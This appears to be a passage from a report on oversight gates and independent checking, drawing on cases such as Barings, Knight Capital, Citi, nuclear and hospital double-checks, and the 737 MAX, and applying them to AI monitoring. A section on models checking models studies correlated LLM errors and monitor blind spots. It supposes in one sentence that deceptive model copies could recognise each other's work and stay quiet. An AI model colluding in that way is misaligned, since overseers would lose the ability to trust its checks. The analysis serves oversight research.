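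There is fairly good evidence that Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act improved companies' accounts. Hollis Ashbaugh-Skaife and colleagues reported in 2008 that companies with weak controls produced less reliable estimates of items such as unpaid bills, and that the estimates improved after auditors confirmed that the companies had fixed the weaknesses. But companies that fix their controls may also be improving in other ways. Peter Iliev addressed this problem in 2010 by comparing otherwise similar companies just above and just below the $75 million threshold for compliance. Those that had to comply reported their earnings more cautiously, but their audit fees roughly doubled, and Iliev estimated that compliance reduced the market value of small companies overall.

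After regulators let auditors concentrate on the largest risks in 2007, the average annual cost for companies subject to the auditor's review fell from $2.87 million to $2.33 million, according to an SEC survey. Weili Ge, Allison Koester and Sarah McVay estimated in 2017 that exempting small companies from the review saved them $388 million in audit fees between 2007 and 2014, but cost them $719 million in earnings because they left undisclosed weaknesses unrepaired. The earnings figure depends on an estimate of how many companies wrongly reported that their controls worked.

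Such misreporting is common even among companies that auditors review. Sarah Rice and David Weber studied companies that had control weaknesses when they published accounts they later corrected. Only about a third had disclosed the weaknesses at the time. An annual test therefore finds some failing controls, but misses them at most companies whose accounts later prove wrong because of them.

### A trader who settled his own trades

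In 1992 the British bank Barings sent Nick Leeson to Singapore, where he came to run both its futures trading and the office that settled and recorded those trades. He was supposed to earn small, nearly riskless profits from price differences between the Singapore and Osaka exchanges. Instead he bet on the direction of markets and hid his losses in an account numbered 88888. By the end of 1994 the hidden loss was £208 million.

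Barings' internal auditors had visited Singapore that summer. They warned that Leeson could start a transaction and then have it settled and recorded as he wished. They recommended taking the settlement work away from him, but the bank didn't. His superiors in London were pleased with the large profits he reported.

London could still have discovered the losses by reconciliation. The exchange required deposits to cover open trades, and Leeson asked London for the money, supposedly for clients. By late February 1995, Barings had sent Singapore about £740 million without matching it to what named clients owed. The Board of Banking Supervision, which investigated for the British government, blamed a failure of the most basic controls. The final loss was £827 million, more than the bank's capital, and the Dutch group ING bought Barings for £1.

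The French bank Société Générale kept trading and settlement apart, but Jérôme Kerviel had worked for several years in the office that processed trades before he became a trader there, so he knew which checks the staff made and when. To hide a large bet on rising share prices, he entered invented trades in the opposite direction, which made his overall risk look small. He cancelled each invented trade before anyone had to confirm it with the other party, then entered another.

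By January 2008 Kerviel had real positions of about €49 billion, more than the bank was worth. Closing them cost the bank €6.4 billion, or €4.9 billion after subtracting his hidden profits from the previous year. An internal inquiry counted about 75 warnings over the preceding years. Control staff had usually followed their instructions, but these did not require them to verify his explanations, some of which he supported with forged emails. In 2016 a French appeal court reduced the damages he owed from €4.9 billion to €1 million because of the bank's own failings.

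Kerviel took only a few days' holiday in 2007. Many banks require traders to take two consecutive weeks off, because a trader who is away cannot keep replacing false trades or answering questions about them. The absence gives a colleague a chance to notice anything the trader has been hiding, even if nobody suspects him.

### Two mistaken payments at Citi

On 11 August 2020, Citibank meant to pay about $7.8 million in interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon. It instead sent them nearly $900 million, most of it the bank's own money, although three people had to agree to the payment. One contractor entered it, another checked it, and a senior Citibank manager approved it.

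The bank's loan software could make the interest payment only by treating the whole loan as if Revlon were repaying it. To keep the principal inside the bank, staff had to direct it to an internal account by filling in three fields, but they filled in only one. The contractors and the manager all believed this was enough, so two further reviews did not correct the error. The software warned that funds would leave the bank but did not give the amount, and the warning looked normal because the interest was supposed to leave.

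Staff noticed the error the next day, when they reviewed transactions. Some lenders returned the money, but others kept about $500 million, arguing that Revlon owed it to them anyway. A trial judge agreed with them in 2021. The appeal court reversed his decision in 2022 because the loan was not yet due and such a surprising repayment should have made the lenders suspect a mistake (Law360, *2nd Circ. Gives Citi Win In $500M Revlon Wire Transfer Fight*, 2022). Citibank settled with all ten remaining lenders in December 2022, more than two years after it found the error (Law360, *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers*).

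In April 2024 the same banking group credited a customer with $81 trillion instead of $280. A payments employee and the official assigned to check the transaction both missed the error, according to *Citi’s $81 trillion mixup underscores the risks of manual processes* (Estrada, 2025). The *Financial Times* reported that staff had used a rarely needed backup screen on which the amount field was prefilled with 15 zeros.

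A third employee found the problem 90 minutes after the bank posted the payment, and the bank reversed it several hours later. The employee, who was not an approver, noticed that the bank's account balances were wrong, which the payment screen did not show. In the Revlon case, the approvers had all looked at the same screen with the same false belief, so their agreement added little assurance.

No money left the bank, according to Reuters' *Citigroup mistakenly credits customer account with $81 trillion* (2025). Citi told Estrada that other controls would have stopped a payment of that size from going out. That is plausible, but the group had ten "near misses" of $1 billion or more that year. A program that refused any amount larger than the bank's total assets would have stopped this error when it was entered, without another reviewer.

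### Knight Capital's eighth server

Knight Capital, an American brokerage, handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares in 2012. That July, its technicians were installing new software on the eight servers that sent its orders to the exchanges, and one technician missed a server. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) records that no second technician reviewed the work and that Knight had no written procedure requiring a review.

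The missed server still contained a trading program that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The program originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when it had filled a customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counting function elsewhere and did not retest the program. The new software reused the signal that had switched the old program on.

On the morning of 1 August, orders carrying that signal reached the eighth server. The old program started and, because it had no working count, kept sending orders to the market. In about 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Knight lost over $460 million and soon had to merge with a competitor.

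The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have averted the disaster. It was probably right, because a colleague who compared the files on all eight servers would have seen the difference without understanding the trading strategy. But the missing reviewer was one of several problems. Before the market opened, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the old program. Nobody acted on them, because Knight had not designed them as alerts. Managers watched the firm's positions grow on a screen that did not show the limits or stop trading when the firm passed them.

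Knight's staff made the fault worse when they tried to fix it. They removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which started the old program on those servers too. The company had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system from the market, so its technicians looked for the cause while the orders continued.

Five months earlier, Knight's chief executive had signed an annual certificate about these controls. It stated that the company had "processes" to comply with the SEC's rule, but not that the controls complied, a difference he hadn't noticed. The reviews behind the certificate had mainly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. They did not cover what would happen if the order-sending software failed. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

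### Would two officials take a bribe?

Segregation of duties offers little protection when colleagues collude to commit fraud. Successful collusion stays hidden, so it is hard to tell from company records how often it happens. Economists have instead used laboratory games to test the "four-eyes principle", which requires two people to make a decision.

Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, recruited 192 participants in Munich. In each of ten rounds, a participant playing a briber could offer an official up to 12 units of play money, which the experimenter tripled. An official who accepted then chose whether to do the briber a favour. The favour cost the official 4 units, gave the briber 16 and took 24 from the public, represented by other participants or a donation to Doctors Without Borders. The same people played together throughout, so an official who took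 the bribe and did nothing might receive smaller bribes later.

In two of the four versions of the game, two officials had to decide together. If they disagreed, they saw each other's choice and tried again. If they still disagreed, they could exchange messages for a minute. If they disagreed even after that, the choice against corruption prevailed, so either official could block a corrupt decision.

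Single officials completed 25% of the possible corrupt deals. Pairs completed 47% when each member received the full bribe and 42% when they shared it, and these differences were statistically significant. If each member had agreed independently at the single officials' rate, pairs would have completed about 6% (0.25 × 0.25). Schikora argues that pairs completed more deals because they were better at working out that cooperating with the briber was profitable over ten rounds. In their messages, arguments about profit also seemed to displace concern for the public.

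This is a reason to doubt that a veto is enough when both people gain from the fraud, but the game left out much of what deters people at work. Players could not report a partner or get caught, and a fixed cost was meant to represent the risk of detection. The stakes were small, with average earnings of €14.37, and the instructions did not mention corruption. The 192 participants also formed only 64 separate groups. Partners had ten rounds to learn to trust each other, which an employer can prevent by rotating staff.

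In *Do two bribe less than one?*, Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019) had two people jointly decide whether to offer a bribe. Adding the second person made no difference when they played once, but it reduced bribes when they played repeatedly. Schikora's pairs of officials, by contrast, were more corrupt over ten rounds. The two results don't contradict each other, because they concern different decisions. Together they suggest that a company shouldn't expect a joint decision by itself to prevent collusion, and should ask what each of the two people stands to gain.

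### Independent validation of banks' models

The financial control closest to AI development is the independent review of the mathematical models banks use to estimate, for example, how many borrowers will default. A flawed model can lead a bank to make thousands of bad loans before anyone notices. In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance known as SR 11-7. It asked banks to have models examined, normally before their first use, by people who had not built them and would not use them.

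If a model gives each of 1,000 borrowers a 2% chance of defaulting within a year, the bank should expect about 20 defaults. The standard deviation is about 4.4 (the square root of 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) if the borrowers default independently, so 45 defaults would then be very strong evidence against the model. But a recession can make many people default at once. A validator therefore has to check both the 2% figure and the assumption of independence, and test the model on data from bad years.

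SR 11-7 called this work "effective challenge". The validators need enough expertise to find faults, enough independence to want to find them, and enough influence to have them corrected. These were weak at JPMorgan Chase in 2012, when its investment office introduced a new model that roughly halved the estimate of how much it could lose in a day. According to the bank's own inquiry, the validators did not examine the model closely enough, and some felt pressure from the investment office to hurry. The model ran on spreadsheets into which someone copied data by hand, and one formula divided by a sum instead of an average, which made the risk look smaller. The office lost about $6.2 billion that year on trades whose risk the model had understated.

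The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. The OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation issued the same text, which they expect to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It retains effective challenge, including the need for independence and influence. But it gives more weight to the rigour of a validation than to where the validators sit in the organisation, so banks have more freedom to decide how separate validators must be from developers.

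Under the new guidance, validation still generally comes before a model's first use. A bank may use a model before validating it for reasons such as "an urgent business need", if it tells those affected about the model's limitations and considers precautions such as restricting its use. The bank itself decides whether a need is urgent, so this exception is much wider than the one for emergencies at nuclear plants. JPMorgan's investment office could have described its wish for a new model as an urgent business need.

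Supervisors also do not criticize a bank merely for failing to follow the guidance. They can still act if poor model control breaks the law or makes the bank unsafe, but they may be able to show this only after a model has done damage. The agencies have a reasonable argument for flexibility, because a small model that forecasts branch visits does not need the same scrutiny as one that sets the bank's capital. But that is a better argument for varying the rules by model than for having no binding rule for the most important ones.

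The guidance covers traditional statistical models and simpler forms of AI. It excludes generative AI, such as language models, and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", and leaves each bank to choose suitable controls for them. KPMG's *Model Risk Management* reports that the agencies plan to ask the industry for information about AI models, including generative AI and agents. For now, a bank that uses an AI agent to predict defaults has to decide for itself who should challenge the agent, although the guidance covers this for a conventional model doing the same job.

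## How much a second checker adds

The three people who agreed to the Revlon payment all made the same mistake. If two reviewers each miss 1% of errors independently, only 1 error in 10,000 gets past both (0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001). Real pairs seldom do that well, because whatever made the first reviewer miss an error often affects the second as well. Safety engineers use the term "dependence" for how much more likely a second checker is to fail when the first has failed.

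### Putting numbers on dependence

Engineers who estimate the risk of nuclear accidents cannot just multiply checkers' error rates, because the result would understate the risk. The *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980) therefore sets out five levels of dependence, with a formula for each. In the table, p is the second checker's own miss rate. The last two columns assume that each checker misses 1% of errors when working alone.

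| Dependence | Chance that the second checker misses what the first missed | With p = 0.01 | Errors that get past both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | p | 1% | 0.01% |
| Low | (1 + 19p)/20 | 6% | 0.06% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6p)/7 | 15% | 0.15% |
| High | (1 + p)/2 | 50.5% | 0.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 1% |

Even low dependence between the two checkers lets through six times as many errors as full independence would. At high dependence, the second checker catches only about half of the errors the first missed, and at complete dependence, the second catches none of them.

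All five formulas have the form a + (1 − a)p. The second checker is certain to repeat the first one's miss in a fraction a of cases, and misses errors at his usual rate, p, in the rest. The fraction a is 1/20 at low dependence, 1/7 at moderate and 1/2 at high. A better second checker therefore helps little if dependence is high. Replacing one who misses 1% of errors with one who misses 0.1% would lower the chance of a repeated miss only from 50.5% to 50.05%. Keeping the original second checker but reducing dependence from high to low would lower it to about 6%.

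Swain and Guttmann chose the weights by judgement, picking values that gave believable results for work at nuclear plants. They rejected a set that put low dependence at about 1/4 because that made it too different from no dependence. Engineers have used the formulas for more than forty years, but Yang and Park (2026) point out in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* that the weights had no documented technical basis.

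Yang and Park tried to measure the weight from mistakes student operators made while starting up a simulated reactor. In one pair of steps, five of 15 students got the earlier step wrong, and one of those five also got the later step wrong, which gives a weight of about 20%. Their estimates for eight pairs ranged from 20% to 100%, each based on only one or two joint failures. These estimates are probably too high for pairs in general, because every pair listed had at least one joint failure. They also concern successive steps in one operation, not one person checking another. Dependence was about 26 percentage points lower when the two steps used different areas of the display, a preliminary result that makes sense if a confusing screen can cause both mistakes.

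A shared tool can have a larger effect. Suppose a technician adjusts three safety instruments and has a 1% chance of setting each one wrongly. If the errors were independent, the chance of getting all three wrong would be one in a million. But he uses the same test equipment for all three, and Swain and Guttmann assumed a 1% chance that he sets it up incorrectly. Half of those mistakes would shift the readings only slightly, so he would adjust the first instrument without suspicion. They estimated that he would become suspicious nine times out of ten when the second also needed adjusting, and that otherwise he would adjust the third as well. The chance of three wrong settings is then about 5 in 10,000 (0.01 × 0.5 × 0.1), or 500 times the chance if the errors were independent.

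Checkers who share no tools and never speak to each other can also tend to miss the same errors, because some errors are harder to see than others. For example, if two proofreaders each miss 0.1% of ordinary misprints but 9.1% of misspelt foreign names, and one error in ten is a misspelt name, each misses 1% of errors overall. Together they miss about 0.08%, eight times the 0.01% predicted by multiplying their individual rates, and nearly all the errors they both miss are misspelt names. A third proofreader with the same education would have the same weakness, while someone who checked only the names against a reference book would catch most of the remaining errors.

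### Independent checks and primed checks

How often a checker misses an error depends heavily on what the checker has to do. Swain and Guttmann had no direct data on checkers at nuclear plants, so they drew on studies of factory inspectors, who found between 30% and 90% of defects, and on their own experience of weapons production. They estimated that a checker misses 10% of errors in routine checks with a written list, and 20% without one. The figure falls to 5% if a colleague specially asks for the check, which tends to make people more alert, and to 1% if the checker takes a measurement of his own.

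They assumed high dependence between successive checkers and gave no credit for a third. In one experiment they describe, experienced electronics inspectors found 45% of defects in the first inspection and about 15% more in each of the next two. The inspectors found far fewer in later inspections and essentially none after the sixth. They knew they were in an experiment and treated it as a challenge, so people doing the same job every day would probably do worse.

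The handbook also describes an assembly plant where a check had lost its purpose. When a worker tightened a bolt, an inspector was supposed to look up the correct force in his own instructions and watch the meter on the wrench. In practice, the inspector asked the worker for the correct force. The worker then tightened the bolt while looking at the inspector instead of the meter, until the inspector said it was fine. An analyst who assumed that this inspector caught 90% of errors would have underestimated the failure rate by a factor of ten.

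Hospital researchers call a check "primed" if the first nurse tells the second something that may influence the result, such as the dose she has calculated. In an independent check, the second nurse works out the dose herself before comparing. For a study published in *BMJ Quality & Safety* in 2021, Johanna Westbrook and colleagues watched nurses give 5,140 drug doses at a children's hospital. Hospital rules required a double check for 3,563 of them. Nurses did a primed check for 92.5% of these and an independent one for only 1%, or 36 doses. The remaining 6.5% had an incomplete check or none.

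When the hospital required double-checking, Westbrook's group found no significant link between a check and fewer errors. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a check, but the 95% interval ran from 35% lower to 21% higher. When nurses double-checked by choice, the odds were 29% lower, with an interval from 5% to 46% lower. Nurses may check more carefully when they have a reason to, or those who volunteer for extra checks may be more careful anyway. The study included only 36 independently checked doses, far too few to show whether independent checks work. But it does show that a hospital can achieve over 90% compliance with a double-checking rule and still get almost none of the independent checks the rule was meant to provide.

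Other hospital evidence is mixed. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* reports a 30% lower risk of omitted doses with double-checking, but cites a systematic review that found too little evidence that two checks are better than one. Most of the studies in that review had not established whether staff checked independently. Staff may also skip most of the check. In a simulation of opioid administration described in *Opioid Room of Horrors*, participants completed a median of one of the seven items on the double-check list. The item they checked most often was the dose, which they checked 48% of the time.

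Hospitals might catch more errors by double-checking fewer drugs. In an Italian survey, *Medical error in neonatal units*, units that double-checked the preparation of only the most dangerous drugs detected errors better than units that double-checked every drug. Units choose their own policies, so other differences between them may explain the result. But the result is consistent with the advice of the American Institute for Safe Medication Practices, which recommends using independent checks selectively so that they do not become a ritual.

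### When there is almost nothing to find

A checker also becomes less reliable as errors become rarer. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to search images for a target, much as airport staff search luggage X-rays for weapons. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, which reviews this research. People who nearly always answer "nothing there" start to give that answer sooner, sometimes before they have looked properly.

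*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites findings that trained radiologists and American airport screeners show the same effect. Breast cancer is found in roughly one in 900 cases in Australia, according to figures in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, so a radiologist there may look at hundreds of healthy images in a row.

When the original work improves, the total number of missed faults can still fall, even though reviewers miss a larger share of them. In 1,000 images, Wolfe's volunteers would miss 35 of 500 targets when targets were common and 3 of 10 when they were rare. But an organisation that measured its reviewers on test sets full of errors would expect them to miss less than a tenth, while in daily work, where errors are rare, they would miss nearly a third. That is a problem for a gate meant mainly to stop one very bad and very unusual act.

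The effect is hard to remove. Wolfe and others later tried seven remedies, including slowing people down and having two people search together. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only one raised the detection of rare targets. In that remedy, searchers were shown bursts of images with many targets and told whether they had been right. It also produced more false alarms. Airports insert fake weapons into X-ray images partly to counter the effect, and this also shows managers how many the screener missed. In breast screening, however, inserted test cases did not raise detection above what two readers achieved.

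### Sagan's warning about redundancy

The political scientist Scott Sagan went further in *Risk Analysis* in 2004, arguing that extra layers of protection can make a system less safe. Many people wanted more guards at American nuclear sites after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and Sagan named three ways adding guards could backfire.

One risk is that the extra layer may introduce a common cause of failure. If each guard has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being willing to help a thief, a site with 20 guards has about a 2% chance of employing at least one who would, and a site with 60 has nearly a 6% chance. Added equipment can also introduce such a failure. At the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit in 1966, a metal plate that the designers had added for safety came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

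People may also neglect work because they expect somebody else to do it, as the crews at Minot did with the missiles. And managers who believe they have a backup may take greater risks. On the evening before the space shuttle *Challenger* launched in January 1986, engineers warned that cold could stop a rubber ring from sealing a joint in the booster rocket. Managers at the company that made the booster overruled them, arguing partly that a second ring would seal the joint if the first did not. The cold affected both rings, and seven people died.

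Swain and Guttmann had already considered whether workers become careless when they know someone will check their work. They accepted that this could happen, but doubted that it would often outweigh the benefit of checking, and knew of no such case in the kind of work they studied. Suppose a worker makes an error in 1% of tasks and the checker misses 10% of those errors, so 0.1% of tasks end with an undetected error. The worker would have to make more than ten times as many errors for the pair to do worse than the worker did alone.

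That reply depends on the checker being independent of the worker. If dependence is high, the same checker misses 55% of the worker's errors, and the benefit disappears if the worker becomes 1.8 times as error-prone. If dependence is complete, the checker catches none of them, so any added carelessness by the worker lets more errors through. The reply also covers only honest mistakes in routine work, not the guard who helps the thief or the manager who launches because there are two O-rings.

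Organisations can make the second check independent, though this takes more work than adding a signature. The second checker can work from different evidence, as the European laboratory does when it tests an imported drug instead of rereading the factory's results. She can record her own answer before she sees the first checker's, so that she isn't influenced by it. She can also report to a different manager, and her employer can insert known errors to measure what she misses. Sagan's argument is strongest against simply adding people who do the same check in the same way.

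### Models that check other models

Ten AI models could replace one human reviewer and check thousands of pieces of work without getting bored, but they may all miss the same errors. John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported a similar problem in 1986, after students at two universities separately wrote 27 versions of the same program. They ran each version on a million test inputs. At least two versions failed together on 1,255 of them, far more than if the failures had been independent. The students had not copied from each other, but they had found the same parts of the problem difficult.

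Language models have more in common than those students, because companies train them by similar methods on much of the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often models make the same mistakes on multiple-choice questions. In one set of 71 models and 14,042 questions, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong answers would give 33%. In another set, of 349 models, the figure was 42%, against 13% by chance.

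Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often, but choosing a model from another company does not guarantee different mistakes. One Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer in 99.87% of the cases where both were wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two. More accurate models also shared more of their mistakes, even after the researchers accounted for company and design.

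The 60% figure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it is not a level of dependence. A judge that marks by its own knowledge passes a wrong answer if it makes the same mistake itself. If the judge is wrong on half the questions that the first model gets wrong, and picks the same wrong answer in 60% of those, it will pass 30% of the first model's errors. Kim and colleagues used models as judges without an answer key. As expected, each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company. It also underrated more accurate models, because it marked their correct answers as wrong wherever it was mistaken.

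An older measure called error consistency comes closer to what Swain and Guttmann had in mind. Suppose two models each answer 90% of questions correctly. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so their results would match on 82%. If their results actually match on 91%, the excess is 9 points out of a possible 18, and the error consistency is 0.5. Both are then wrong on 5.5% of questions, so when one is wrong, the other is wrong 55% of the time. The formula for high dependence also gives 55% when p = 0.1. For two equally accurate models, error consistency equals the weight a.

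Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) refined this measure in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Their version counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for the probability each model gave each answer, so its values no longer translate directly into the handbook's weights. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in its group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions explained little of this trend, and its cause remains unclear.

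Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge the written answers of other models. One judge, from Alibaba's Qwen family, scored a smaller Qwen model at 71% and a Llama model from Meta at 67%, although the Llama model got 51% of the multiple-choice versions of the questions right and the smaller Qwen model got 41%. All nine judges favoured models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy.

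These results justify scepticism about panels of models that vote, but they don't give an error rate for a model that monitors agents in 2026. Both teams relied mainly on multiple-choice questions, and developers have since replaced most of the models tested. Unlike a model answering from memory, a monitor can also run the code that an agent wrote and compare the output with a known answer. If it does, a false belief that the two models share matters much less. But if a model is deceptive, two copies of it might recognise each other's work and keep quiet, as Clymer and colleagues feared graders would. The second copy could then add no protection, even against errors that both can see.

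### People who approve what AI has prepared

A human approver is a different kind of checker from a model, so their mistakes should overlap less. This benefit shrinks if the person relies on the model's account of the work instead of looking for evidence themselves, a tendency psychologists call automation bias.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick demonstrated automation bias in 1999 with a simulated flight task. Some volunteers had the help of a computer that was usually right but failed to point out certain events. They responded correctly to 59% of those events, although the instruments were in front of them. Volunteers who watched the instruments without the computer responded correctly to 97%. The following year, the researchers and a colleague tested crews of two, who missed as many events as people working alone and were just as likely to follow wrong advice that the instruments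 contradicted. Training people about automation bias made them less likely to follow wrong advice, but no better at noticing what the computer had left out.

Experience only partly helps reviewers when the suggestion they are checking is wrong, which is when a hospital would most need them. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. Very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

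How the work is arranged can make a large difference. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments in 2024 and found that people with AI help did better on average than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. In a Swedish trial of about 80,000 women, Kristina Lång and colleagues used AI to decide whether each mammogram needed one radiologist or two. The radiologists also saw what the AI had marked. They found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 under the usual reading by two radiologists, and did 44% less reading.

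None of these experiments involved people approving a step in AI training, where the approver may have less evidence than a radiologist looking at an image. An engineer who reads a model's summary of tests that the same model designed and ran is making a primed check. Her check would be more independent if she picked some of the raw test records herself and wrote down her conclusion before reading the summary.

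Having an AI sort actions before a human reviews them can at least ease the problem of rare errors. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 actions by agents are harmful, and that a monitor flags 90 of them along with 1% of the harmless ones. A human reviewer then sees 1,089 cases, of which 8% are harmful instead of 0.1%, so she is more likely to stay alert. But the ten harmful actions that the monitor missed never reach her. If she also checked 1,000 randomly chosen unflagged actions, she would have only about a 10% chance of seeing any of the ten. To learn what the monitor misses, the company would have to plant harmful actions of its own and count how many get through.

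## What kept these gates working and what made them hollow

Even a reviewer who catches every error protects nobody if the work can go ahead without her approval. The four industries differ in how much power they give reviewers and in what happens to people who bypass them.

| Feature | Drug trials and approval | Batch release | Nuclear work | Payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If nobody acts | A first trial may start after 30 days if an ethics board agrees, but a sale must wait | The batch stays in quarantine | Work stops at a hold point, but a running reactor keeps running | The payment waits, if the software enforces the rule |
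| Independence of the decider | Government agency, partly funded by company fees | Employee or contractor of the manufacturer, whom the state can suspend | Colleague at a weapon, or a company inspector at a reactor | Colleagues in the same company |
| Source of the evidence | The company's trials, which the agency inspects and often re-analyses | The company's records and audits, plus a laboratory analysis of most imports | Direct sight of the work | Company records, compared with bank statements |
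| Personal liability | Very little | Loss of the right to practise | Loss of certification or, for reactor operators, of a licence | Usually only loss of the job |
| Exceptions | Accelerated approval, with a confirmatory trial to follow | Minor unexpected deviations, if the batch meets its specification | Emergencies only | Largely up to each company |
| Outside enforcement | The FDA can halt trials and block sales | National inspectors and licensing authorities | The NRC at reactors, military inspectors at bases | Auditors and the SEC, for listed companies |

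None of these gates is strong in every respect. The FDA is the most independent decision-maker, but it depends largely on evidence that companies produce. A technician who checks a colleague's work on a nuclear weapon sees that work herself, but the colleague may be a friend. Personal liability gives a Qualified Person a reason to refuse, but FDA reviewers manage without it, so it is probably useful but not necessary for every gate.

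### Five conditions for a durable gate

The histories of these gates suggest five conditions for keeping a gate effective: work stops unless somebody consents, people who have the right to refuse sometimes use it, their careers do not depend on keeping to the schedule, somebody records and counts the exceptions, and an outside body punishes those who bypass the gate.

The default matters because officials usually have doubts before they have proof. Frances Kelsey had doubts about thalidomide, and NRC staff had doubts about the Davis-Besse reactor, but both companies could go ahead unless an official acted. Requiring consent matters most where the harm would be large or hard to reverse, so letting a trial start unless the regulator objects is easier to defend for a small first drug trial.

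A right to refuse has little effect if people expect it never to be used. The NRC halted safety-related construction at Zimmer although the plant was almost finished, so other builders had reason to take its inspectors seriously. At Barings, the internal auditors could only make recommendations, which the bank ignored. A gate that rarely refuses can still work, though, because companies may drop weak drugs before the FDA has to reject them.

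Reviewers also need to be able to refuse without damaging their careers. JPMorgan's model validators felt pressure from the office whose model they were checking, and construction workers at Zimmer harassed the quality inspectors. Being on the company's payroll doesn't by itself prevent a reviewer from refusing, since a Qualified Person may worry more about losing her profession than about annoying a manager.

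A record of exceptions helps only if it reaches somebody who gains nothing from them. A reactor operator who departs from the licence in an emergency must report it within an hour, so the regulator can see how often this happens. At Minot, shortcuts built up for years without anyone counting them. At Tokaimura, the company wrote its shortcut into its own manual, where it looked like an approved procedure.

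Of the five conditions, outside enforcement has the best evidence. Peter Iliev found that companies just above the section 404 size threshold reported more cautiously than those just below it. But a penalty does little unless regulators can discover that a gate was bypassed, and the FDA needed an insider to discover this at Ranbaxy.

### Boeing's delegated certification

The list comes from the same cases it explains, so it needs to be tested on others. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. Both times a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, new flight-control software that repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft in March 2017 after leaving much of the checking to "authorized representatives", Boeing employees who examine designs on the FAA's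 behalf.

The fullest account of the FAA's gate is *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. Boeing could not sell the aircraft without the FAA's consent and had to apply for exceptions. One exception, for example, let it leave out a modern system that shows pilots which faults to deal with first.

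The other three conditions were weak. In a November 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room, and Boeing gave the chief engineer restricted stock options to thank him for keeping to the schedule. FAA experts objected to some designs, including the MAX's rudder cables, but their managers overruled them. In 2015 Boeing agreed to pay $12 million to settle a series of FAA enforcement cases, and up to $24 million more if it broke the agreement. Boeing reportedly missed some of its obligations, but by June 2019 the FAA had not imposed the further penalties.

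The list therefore correctly predicts a hollow gate, but it misses part of what went wrong. In 2013 Boeing staff planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might lead to more certification work and pilot training. A representative agreed. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the result catastrophic. Federal guidance assumes pilots respond within four seconds. Four representatives knew about the test, and the House committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA, which did not require them to.

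In March 2016 Boeing gave MCAS more power to move the aircraft's stabiliser at low speed. Hours later the FAA agreed to let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed did not know about the redesign, and without that information braver officials might have made the same decision.

The list is worse at explaining the decades before the MAX. The FAA has relied on delegation for more than 50 years, and regulators in other countries use it too. Company engineers presumably worked to schedules all that time, yet flying became much safer. The condition about careers implies that trouble should have come long before 2018. Perhaps delegation was safe until the FAA gave manufacturers more authority under a programme it set up in 2005. Or perhaps engineers' knowledge of their own aircraft makes up for some of the independence they lack.

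### *Challenger* and the normalisation of deviance

The space shuttle *Challenger* is a harder case for the list. Before each launch, contractors certified in writing that their parts were ready, and managers at successively higher levels of NASA reviewed the certificates. The managers could refuse to launch, and had called off the launch the day before the disaster because of crosswinds. They also had a formal procedure for waivers. NASA was under pressure to launch often, and no outside regulator could stop a launch, but this gate would still have scored higher on the list than Boeing's.

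The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, had waived a launch constraint imposed because of damaged seals for six flights in a row. The top two levels of management did not know about the constraint or the waivers. They also did not know that engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised against launching below 53°F (12°C). Mulloy testified that he had told everyone about the damage, but the readiness papers for the flight, several inches thick, did not mention it.

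After the Challenger disaster, many people concluded that NASA managers had broken the rules to keep to the schedule. The sociologist Diane Vaughan went to the archives expecting to find the same, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. Instead, she found that the managers had followed NASA's rules throughout, as she explains in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998).

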